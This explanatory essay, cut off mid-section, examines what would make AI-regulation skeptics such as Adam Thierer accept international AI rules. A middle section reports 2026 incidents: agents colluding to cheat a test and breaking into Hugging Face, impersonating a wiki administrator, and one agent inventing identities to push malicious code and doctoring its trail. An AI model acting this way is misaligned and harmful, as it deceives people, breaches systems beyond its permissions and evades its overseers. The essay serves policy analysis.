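# What accelerationists and libertarian regulation skeptics say would justify international AI rules

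## Who the skeptics are and what counts as a condition

International AI rules are arrangements between states about artificial intelligence. They range from light ones, such as a regular meeting between two governments, to heavy ones, such as a worldwide ban on building more capable systems. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far tried only the light kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a standing dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

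People who want heavier rules fear serious damage, meaning mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or the disabling of essential services across a country or more. Their opponents reply that such rules would hold back a technology that does far more good than harm, or would give governments a power they cannot use well. Few of these opponents reject every rule in every circumstance. Several have said what would change their minds, and others base their case on a fact that might change. These conditions show what evidence could persuade opponents, though some kinds of evidence would come too late because they appear only once the damage occurs.

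### Three groups of skeptics

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that slowing it is the greater danger. The purest example is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer, launched it under the name Beff Jezos with a tweet in May 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written as beff, Verdon argues from thermodynamics and evolution that competition and markets adapt better than central control. On this view, a global AI regulator would be a mistake even if honest and capable people ran it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a critical academic treatment, argues that the movement's trust in markets to steer technology is more worrying than its trust in technology itself.

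Techno-optimist investors and writers share the enthusiasm but mostly leave out the physics. The group's best-known text is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, present it as an argument that technology brings growth and abundance. The manifesto is more combative than that description. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes its list of enemy ideas, which includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Writers near this group include Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin promotes a variant called d/acc, which favours speeding up defensive and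 decentralised technology first.

Libertarian policy analysts work at think tanks such as the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, or write for the magazine *Reason*. Their subject is agencies, statutes and liability, and their usual complaint concerns the regulator more than the speed of AI. They tend to want existing law, insurance and industry codes to have the first try. That leaves room for some coordination. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato commentary, calls a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions unanswered. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable models at any given time.)

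The groups overlap. The libertarian magazine Reason interviewed the founder of e/acc at length in *Guillaume Verdon*. According to the show notes, Andreessen once called Verdon's Beff Jezos account a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Financial interests don't separate the groups neatly either. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Verdon co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models and had raised about $14 million in seed funding by the time of the interview.

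Still, an author's group matters because the groups object for different reasons. Proof that a model is dangerous might persuade someone who doubts the danger, but it would do much less to persuade someone who already accepts the danger and distrusts the government that would enforce the rule.

### Two ways of placing the burden of proof

Much of the argument is about who has to prove what. Permissionless innovation is the principle that new technology is allowed by default and restricted only once someone makes a serious case against it. Under the precautionary principle, a technology stays restricted until someone shows that it is safe. Adam Thierer is the analyst most closely associated with the term "permissionless innovation". *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist for policymakers that he wrote with Wilt for the Mercatus Center, compares the two principles and recommends the permissive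 one as the general rule. In *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (2022), Thierer compared the two defaults to a green light and a red light, and in a Manhattan Institute interview he said innovators should be "innocent until proven guilty".

Under permissionless innovation, for example, anyone may build and sell a car, and lawmakers respond to crashes as they learn what causes them. A strict precautionary principle would instead require the maker to show first that the car will hurt nobody, which no early maker could have done. Thierer argues in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles in advance, although they became safer only because people built them, watched them fail and improved them.

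The example also shows that the permissive default relies on trial and error, which works only when society can survive the errors. A car crash may kill the people in it, but others can still redesign the brakes. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, make this point with nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private buyers acquire freely while lawmakers waited to see what happened. They suspect that support for a hands-off policy on AI usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubt about how capable AI will become. If they are right, more capable AI could lead many skeptics to reconsider, even if they have never stated this as a condition.

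Neither principle is as rigid in practice as its critics claim. Winter and Bullock distinguish a "hard" precautionary principle, which would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, from the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. The best-known official wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, is also mild. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not require anyone to prove a technology harmless. Critics still say the precautionary principle has a "paralysing effect" on decisions, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*.

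Thierer and Wilt make an exception to permissionless innovation, accepting targeted legal measures where there is potential for "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible harm". The Rio Declaration also treats grave and irreversible harm as a special case, so the two positions seem closer than one might expect. They differ on how certain the harm must be, which is also what much of the dispute over AI rules is about. The Rio Declaration lets governments act under uncertainty, while Thierer and Wilt want the potential harm to be clear.

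### From talks to a ban

International AI rules vary so much that it isn't useful to ask a skeptic whether they would accept them in general. The main kinds can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest by how much freedom each state gives up over its own AI development.

| Kind of rule | What the states undertake |
|---|---|
| Talks | To meet and discuss risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | To warn each other quickly when a model causes a serious incident |
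| Shared standards | To evaluate and secure models by common methods |
| Joint testing before release | To test the most capable models together, or by a procedure both trust, before the public can use them |
| Binding limits | To keep development under an agreed ceiling, for instance on computing power or on the pace of improvement |
| Ban | To stop building a class of systems altogether |

By November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to the two weakest, at least on paper. Their September agreement covered the dialogue and a communications channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either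 side should do after an alert. The article also cites the writer Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some plans and proposals go further. The two governments intend to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That is a step towards shared standards, but it does not mean adopting the same methods. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also included pre-release checks on advanced systems in the expected American agenda. China's public summary did not list them, and Bessent's reported remarks do not establish that the two countries would carry them out jointly.

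Binding limits have had support from inside the industry since July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*). Such limits need verification, which means checking that the parties are keeping the agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on frontier development, but many skeptics doubt it. A full ban has the least support. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development in the near future, and they think it a bad idea anyway.

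A skeptic can accept the lower steps of this ladder and reject the higher ones. Thierer's R Street Institute study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, rejects a global regulatory authority, a ban and a pause, but it calls continuous communication and coordination between countries essential and accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI. Such treaties complicate the ladder, because greater legal force does not always mean stricter rules. A treaty against a particular misuse may bind its parties in law and still leave them free to build whatever models they like.

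### Stated and implied conditions

A stated condition is something an author has said would make them accept a rule they now oppose. The exception in Thierer and Wilt's checklist comes close to a model case. The checklist ordinarily rules out new restrictions, but the exception allows targeted measures where the potential harm is clear, catastrophic, immediate and irreversible. Applying it to AI treaties takes some care, because the checklist concerns technology policy in general and its chief examples of truly hard problems are human cloning and genetic experimentation. It does not settle whether advanced AI now belongs in the same class, and it does not cover agreements between states.

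An implied condition is an objection that would no longer apply if some fact changed, although the author has not promised to change their mind. For example, the R Street study calls bans and pauses futile because many nations "would never agree" to give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing. That objection would lose its basis if the major powers did agree and each could check on the others.

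Thierer would not have to support the agreement even if rival states became willing to accept it. The same study calls control through a global authority "both unwise and unlikely to work", and the states' acceptance would answer only the second objection. Implied conditions often have this limit, because people who oppose a policy usually have more than one reason and mention the most convenient, so others may remain after that one is removed. Reading an implied condition as a promise attributes to the author a commitment they did not make. Some opponents name no condition, which leaves nothing to test, even if it would be easy to guess one.

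### Four questions to ask of a condition

A condition should be observable, so that people who disagree about AI can look at the same event and agree on whether it meets the condition. A week-long power failure across a whole country would pass this test. A "compelling case" for regulation, the phrase Thierer and Wilt use in defining their default, is harder to judge because each side may find different things compelling. Thierer concedes in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that both camps have collectively failed to agree on what counts as "technological harm".

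Evidence is early if people can observe it long enough before serious damage to agree on rules and enforce them. Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers, and that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. International rules take longer still, because governments must also negotiate them. A condition that requires a demonstrated catastrophe cannot provide early evidence, because it is met only after the damage is done. A condition that requires a demonstrated *potential* for catastrophe might, if a laboratory test on a model could count as the demonstration.

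A condition must also be possible to meet. Someone who will accept a treaty only if no country could ever cheat on it, or a regulator only if it has no interests of its own, is refusing while appearing to negotiate. Accelerationists object to strict precaution for the same reason, since nobody can prove that a new machine will never hurt anyone. In fairness, the proof they ask for should be held to the same standard.

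The last question is whether the author has committed to changing their view if the condition is met. Many passages that sound like commitments are looser than that. Thierer and Wilt write that policymakers "can" adopt targeted measures in the gravest cases, but they don't pledge to support any. A firm commitment would also name the rule, because an author who would support a better hotline after a serious AI incident has not agreed to a limit on computing power.

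## The 2026 agent incidents and the call for an international slowdown

Several of the skeptics' conditions depend on whether AI has done grave harm or shown that it could. The best evidence so far comes from 2026, when AI agents acted outside their test environments several times. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. These incidents helped turn international pacing, a deliberate slowdown in developing the most capable models, from a minority cause into one that the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed.

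### Four incidents

The earliest incident began in May. Agents run by OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). On 26 May they began making some edits under what appeared to be the name of a site administrator. The direct victims were the wiki's operators and the person whose name the agents used, and they seem to have lost little money. The delay in disclosure is more troubling. The public learned of the episode only in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months.

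The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was far larger. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models on a standard set of cybersecurity problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later investigated without payment from OpenAI. According to Techdirt, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating and had formed large teams to cheat on the test. In less than a week, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files to their main message board. About 700 of the agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the METR report, had expected to find that only a few agents had got out.

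In its first statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models. By August, the list of what the agents had reached was longer. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets, one database, internal credentials, computing clusters and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that an unauthorised software change had shipped, but Dubach cautions that the agents may still have had the access to make one. METR's investigation left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so its report isn't a full account of the damage.

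Disclosure was fairly quick compared with the wiki case. Hugging Face went public on 16 July, a week after the first agent actions in its logs, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face was more forthcoming than OpenAI, and at the end of July *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed open questions.

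Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with first flagging the intrusion, and its staff then used language models to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 logged events. This helps the skeptics, since it is fair evidence for the view, found in Buterin's d/acc, that the answer to dangerous AI is better defensive AI.

During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files, some containing harmful code, directly to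 real people. AISI describes attempts, so the known harm fell mainly on the people the agent tried to deceive. The institute's own security alert first drew attention to the agent, and AISI had published a report by 9 September, when Techdirt quoted it.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways, reading public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and public data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no access to SEC accounts or non-public information and no changes to SEC systems. The research lab Transluce found a crude attempt to hack a Department of Education site, apparently by OpenAI agents. The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect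 on its website or databases.

Transluce also found unexpected activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states, though it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI. The financial loss seems to have been negligible. OpenAI discovered the visits late, when it reviewed its agents' past internet use, and Transluce gave it further details that were publicly available online. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

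### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Much of the press used the word "rogue", including Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* and CBS News in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. OpenAI's own phrase is "misaligned model activity", meaning that a system behaved in ways its developer didn't want.

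Moody has a point. "Rogue" suggests a machine that has abandoned its instructions for a purpose of its own, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test by forbidden means. The word also draws attention away from the people who set up the test. Dubach argues that the incident involved a whole system, including the tools, permissions and monitoring around the model, which people at OpenAI chose. But a better word would not make the conduct less serious, because a maintainer who receives malicious code from an invented person has the same problem whatever the sender is called.

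The choice of word matters for policy because it affects who should answer for the damage. If the incidents were ordinary negligence by one company, lawsuits and existing computer-crime law look reasonable, and libertarian analysts prefer those remedies. If the same behaviour is likely to appear in any sufficiently capable agent, a rule that covers one company or one country will miss most of the problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, takes the second view. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face intrusion had happened to it.

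### Amodei's plan for pacing

AI company employees had asked for this before Amodei, in their July statement. IFP, a Washington think tank, says over 1,300 people signed it. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Then on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) treats the resignation as the start of the week of public argument in which Amodei's essay appeared.

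Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which he says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face intrusion. He concedes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

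Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He argues that an extra year or two would be well spent now.

The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
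2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

The third step contains the international rules. Reason quotes Amodei's proposal that the United States and China test their models before release for acute risks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). A "global standards body" could oversee the tests. On the scale from talks to a ban, joint testing before release is well above anything the two governments have agreed to. Amodei admits that giving such a body real power would be hard, and that "the difficulty will be in verification that both sides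 don't have secret models", since a country could submit one model for testing and secretly use another.

Without a deal of this kind, Amodei's plan allows only a modest slowdown. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because China would move ahead if they slowed by more. A verified agreement would allow a longer slowdown because both sides would slow together. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but complains that Amodei never says what a "lead" consists of, how large it is or how it becomes military dominance. This is a serious gap because the lead has to be measured to determine how much of a slowdown the plan permits.

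The Hugging Face intrusion and the AISI incident both happened during model evaluations. A treaty that requires more testing would therefore also need standards for containing the models being tested, or the testing could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with the essay, as did Senators Bernie Sanders, Ruben Gallego and Jon Ossoff. The essayist Venkatesh Rao has also supported pacing, while libertarian writers at Cato and *Reason* replied that the plan relies on a government able to regulate fairly. The executives' support is striking because their companies stand to lose a lot from a slowdown that binds only some of them. However, agreeing with the essay didn't commit any of the executives to the joint testing in step three.

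Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares the plan's evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks the evaluators are closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, because they would depend on the company's goodwill, earn much less than the employees they work beside and might later apply for jobs there. This is the familiar worry about regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Karpf's solution is more government power, which most libertarians would refuse.

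### A limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is mostly about American legislation. The essay calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and a government power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage that bears directly on the libertarian case. In it, Amodei supports keeping companies liable for harms they cause through lack of reasonable care, but rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety.

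The most novel proposal is what Amodei calls a speed limit. After finishing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build its successor, while leaving the model available for other uses. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

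How much would this slow things down? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait after every model improvement | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until the same point |
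| One six-week delay in training, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

These medians come from wide distributions and depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps are small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher, comparing the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

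Lifland also notes that Amodei says little about other countries in the second essay. Amodei applauds the American incident hotline with China and repeats his support for coordination and export controls, but he goes into detail only about domestic policy. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei writes in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, however, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if he thinks such a freeze isn't achievable for now. Amodei is not a regulation skeptic, but his condition has the same form as some of the skeptics' conditions,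 and meeting it depends on solving the verification problem, which he had already called the hard part.

### How governments responded

The first official reaction came on 8 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, when Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 14 September, just after the essay appeared, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the news agency AP reported. A verified agreement could answer Bessent's objection and the R Street study's, but a Chinese promise would not answer Trump, who denied the danger itself.

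The Center for American Progress nevertheless urged the administration to raise pacing with China. It proposed, among other things, that the two countries define in advance a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige them to slow down. Governments would write this condition themselves, so they would not have to argue about the threshold during a crisis. The September agreement came with no such public threshold.

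On 29 September leading AI companies made a voluntary, "morally binding" commitment. A moral obligation may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but a court cannot enforce it. Amodei's second essay credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with advocating steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. Both are domestic measures and place no obligation on China.

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, though Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human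 control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. The talks are a large shift from the "hoax" remark two months earlier, but they remain far from joint testing or a binding limit.

### Intrusion without serious damage

None of the four incidents comes near serious damage as defined here. Nobody died and no essential service went down. People lost control of some agents, but only temporarily, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. The incidents therefore don't meet the standard of someone who demands a catastrophe before accepting international rules.

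The incidents show that agents can break into another company's systems without being told to, that hundreds of them can work together on it, and that an agent may deceive real people in the process. A skeptic could once have dismissed all this as speculation, but that is much harder now. This matters for Thierer and Wilt's exception, which covers the *potential* for catastrophic harm. The intrusion supports part of the case because it shows the behaviour. The rest depends on Amodei's inference that more capable agents would behave as badly and do far more damage, and a skeptic can reasonably answer that training and defences will improve as well. His forecast does at least give a period of 6 to 12 months, which runs from March to September 2027.

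Evidence also has to reach people in time to be useful. OpenAI's agents were impersonating a wiki administrator in May, six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about the wiki as early as Techdirt suggests, it may have been able to warn other companies before July. Instead, Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked it without knowing whose system it was.

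## Adam Thierer and the treaty critics: grave harm and verifiable compliance

The agent incidents of 2026 fell well short of serious damage, and the United States and China have so far agreed to little beyond talks and an incident channel. A skeptic could oppose going further because the danger may not be grave enough to justify restricting a technology in advance, or because rival states may have no way to check each other's compliance. Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, has written about both objections. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, concentrates on whether an agreement could work.

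### Two tests for a global rule

Thierer made his case against a global AI regulator in June 2023, in the R Street Institute study. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Sam Altman had suggested that AI probably needed a global regulatory body, and others wanted governments to cap the size of the models that companies could build without approval. Thierer thought that supporters of such schemes often avoided two questions:

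1. How practical are global regulatory controls?
2. Could efforts to address global AI risks create different, and even bigger, existential risks?

A proposal has to pass both tests. A worldwide ban that worked perfectly would still fail if enforcing it required a world police state.

Thierer argues that "existential" risk should refer to threats to humanity's continued existence, and that critics who apply the word to social media weaken it. People who hear that every new technology could end civilisation will stop listening to warnings about the few that might. This is sensible, but he doesn't apply the same definition to the costs of regulation. He says that a country that falls behind its military rivals faces an existential risk, and so does a society that blocks inventions that might have made it safer. Most such losses wouldn't end humanity. Anyone who applies the second test fairly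 should judge the danger and the remedy by the same standard.

Thierer's doubts about practicality start with software, which is information and so harder for inspectors to track than a drone or a centrifuge. Developers can also move to whichever country treats them best. Governments were spending heavily to get more computing power, and Britain had just set aside £900 million for an AI research facility and a very powerful supercomputer. Thierer adds that people can do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware, but his source is a 2016 article. By 2023, training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips, so his point holds for small models but not for the ones the open letter wanted to pause.

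For the second test, Thierer challenges the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed unusually specific controls for technologies that could destroy civilisation. These include restricting access to key materials, deterring people who might misuse a technology, and, most controversially, surveillance that would let authorities stop a destructive act before it happened. Thierer asks who would set up, fund and run such a system. He doubts that any global body could persuade every government to let it watch all scientific work in real time, and he fears that a system able to do so would be highly repressive. It would also discourage useful research, because nobody can monitor only the bad uses of robotics.

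This is a good argument against watching every researcher on Earth, but a much weaker one against inspecting a few dozen very large data centres, which is closer to what many treaty proposals involve. Thierer finds more merit in Bostrom's milder measures, including restrictions on key materials, at least for autonomous weapons.

Thierer also writes in the study that precautionary rules may be necessary for specific AI applications that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He makes a similar concession about autonomous "killer robots" but rejects a global ban on them. He argues that civilian and military robots share too much technology. For example, an exoskeleton that strengthens a soldier could also help a paralysed person walk.

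### What earlier weapons treaties achieved

Thierer credits an effective international effort for the fall in the world's nuclear weapons from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. But he also asks how much of that success came from treaties and how much from the enormous cost of making a bomb. Nobody can say, and the question matters because the cost of materials would do little to limit software.

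The other treaties in the R Street study have worse records. After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale, and South Africa and Iraq also ignored the treaty. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Russia dropped out of its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023.

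These failures have different causes. The Soviet Union cheated in secret, the countries in the landmine case never joined the treaty, and North Korea left openly. Better verification would help with secret cheating but do little about the other two problems. The biological weapons case is weaker evidence against treaties than it looks because, as Thierer notes, that convention lacked any real enforcement mechanism. A supporter of strict inspections could just as well cite it to show what happens when nobody checks compliance.

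Thierer concludes that unenforceable treaties will not meaningfully constrain the development of powerful systems. He instead recommends "soft law", meaning norms and informal agreements that courts don't enforce. He says governments should talk constantly, as Washington and Moscow did over their Cold War hotline, and engineering bodies should write technical standards through the kind of rough consensus used to build the internet. Small groups of countries can act where the United Nations is deadlocked. He even considers a semi-official body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which might audit AI developers and award seals of approval.

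On the scale from talks to a ban, these proposals cover talks, an incident channel and shared standards. Thierer accepts these steps without further evidence of danger. The dispute is about joint testing and binding limits.

### How grave the harm must be

For Thierer's standard of harm one has to go back to the 2016 edition of his book *Permissionless Innovation*, which shares its title with the checklist he wrote with Wilt. Readers of the first edition had asked him, more than anything else, when precaution does make sense. He answered that "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". A table beside the passage gives the opposite of each word and adds a test of probability:

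| Precaution might make sense if the harm is | It generally doesn't if the harm is |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

The probability test is the hardest to defend. Suppose an AI system had a 2 per cent chance of killing 50 million people. Nobody would call that highly probable, yet the expected toll is one million deaths. Thierer also tells policymakers to settle these cases by benefit-cost analysis, which normally weighs the size of a harm by its likelihood. That analysis would give great weight to the 2 per cent risk, so his table and his method can lead to different conclusions. His examples fit the method better than the probability test. He mentions uranium and bazookas as obvious cases for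 restriction, although most people who wanted a bazooka would probably never fire it at anyone.

"Tangible" is easier to apply. An epidemic qualifies, and so does a grid failure that shuts down hospitals. The July intrusion at Hugging Face doesn't, because the agents reached data and credentials but injured nobody. Loss of control over AI systems is hard to classify because it isn't itself a physical injury, but if governments wait for injuries, they may be unable to regain control.

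The intrusion also fails the test of irreversibility, since Hugging Face contained it. Mass death would meet that test. The release of a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would also meet it in a sense, because people can copy them faster than any authority can recall them. Thierer contrasts "catastrophic" with "mundane" and "trivial", but many harms fall in between. The botnet that Amodei fears might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far from trivial, but the world economy would recover. Thierer's test includes no threshold, in deaths or dollars, for deciding such cases.

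A treaty can still prevent an "immediate" harm if the word means that the harm would follow too quickly for anyone to step in once someone built or released the technology. A nuclear explosion is immediate in this sense, and governments have negotiated about nuclear weapons for decades without waiting for a launch. If "immediate" means that the harm is about to happen, a treaty will nearly always come too late, because states take years to negotiate one.

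The uranium example supports the second reading, but the table supports the first because it contrasts "immediate" harms with those on an unclear timeline. The timeline for dangerous AI is unclear, since even Amodei's near-term estimate of 6 to 12 months is only a forecast.

People also tend to misjudge how close a fast-growing danger is. Winter and Bullock give the examples of epidemiologists who, in early 2020, dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu, and of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. A harm that doubles every few months can look distant until shortly before it arrives. Thierer gives an example of the opposite error, Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life, and perhaps all life on the planet, would end before the century was out unless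 a single government held all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. Because both kinds of error happen, a rule that requires an immediate harm protects against false alarms but delays action on real dangers.

Thierer's later wording is looser. In the R Street study he writes that everyone would agree that killer-robot scenarios are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some precautionary regulation may be required to avoid them. He leaves out "immediate" and "highly probable", and he treats these scenarios as at most theoretically possible. His closing summary includes both terms but joins the list with "or", ending with harms "directly threatening to life and limb in some fashion". Taken literally, this means that any one of the qualities would justify precaution. He can't have meant that, since almost every machine poses some tangible risk.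 Still, the killer-robot passage suggests that he will accept precaution against a sufficiently terrible harm before it is close, so supporters of AI treaties should quote it to him.

Even if a harm passed every test, Thierer would not go straight to a treaty. He writes that bilateral or unilateral action may be necessary in limited cases when threats to national security are "clearer and more immediate". The measures he discusses include sanctions, export controls and sabotage. His example of sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and was probably a joint American and Israeli operation. He worries that such attacks could escalate, but thinks governments may turn to them because they have no better option. A proven AI danger could therefore make states more aggressive towards each other unless they had an agreement they could trust.

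### The case against a treaty nobody can check

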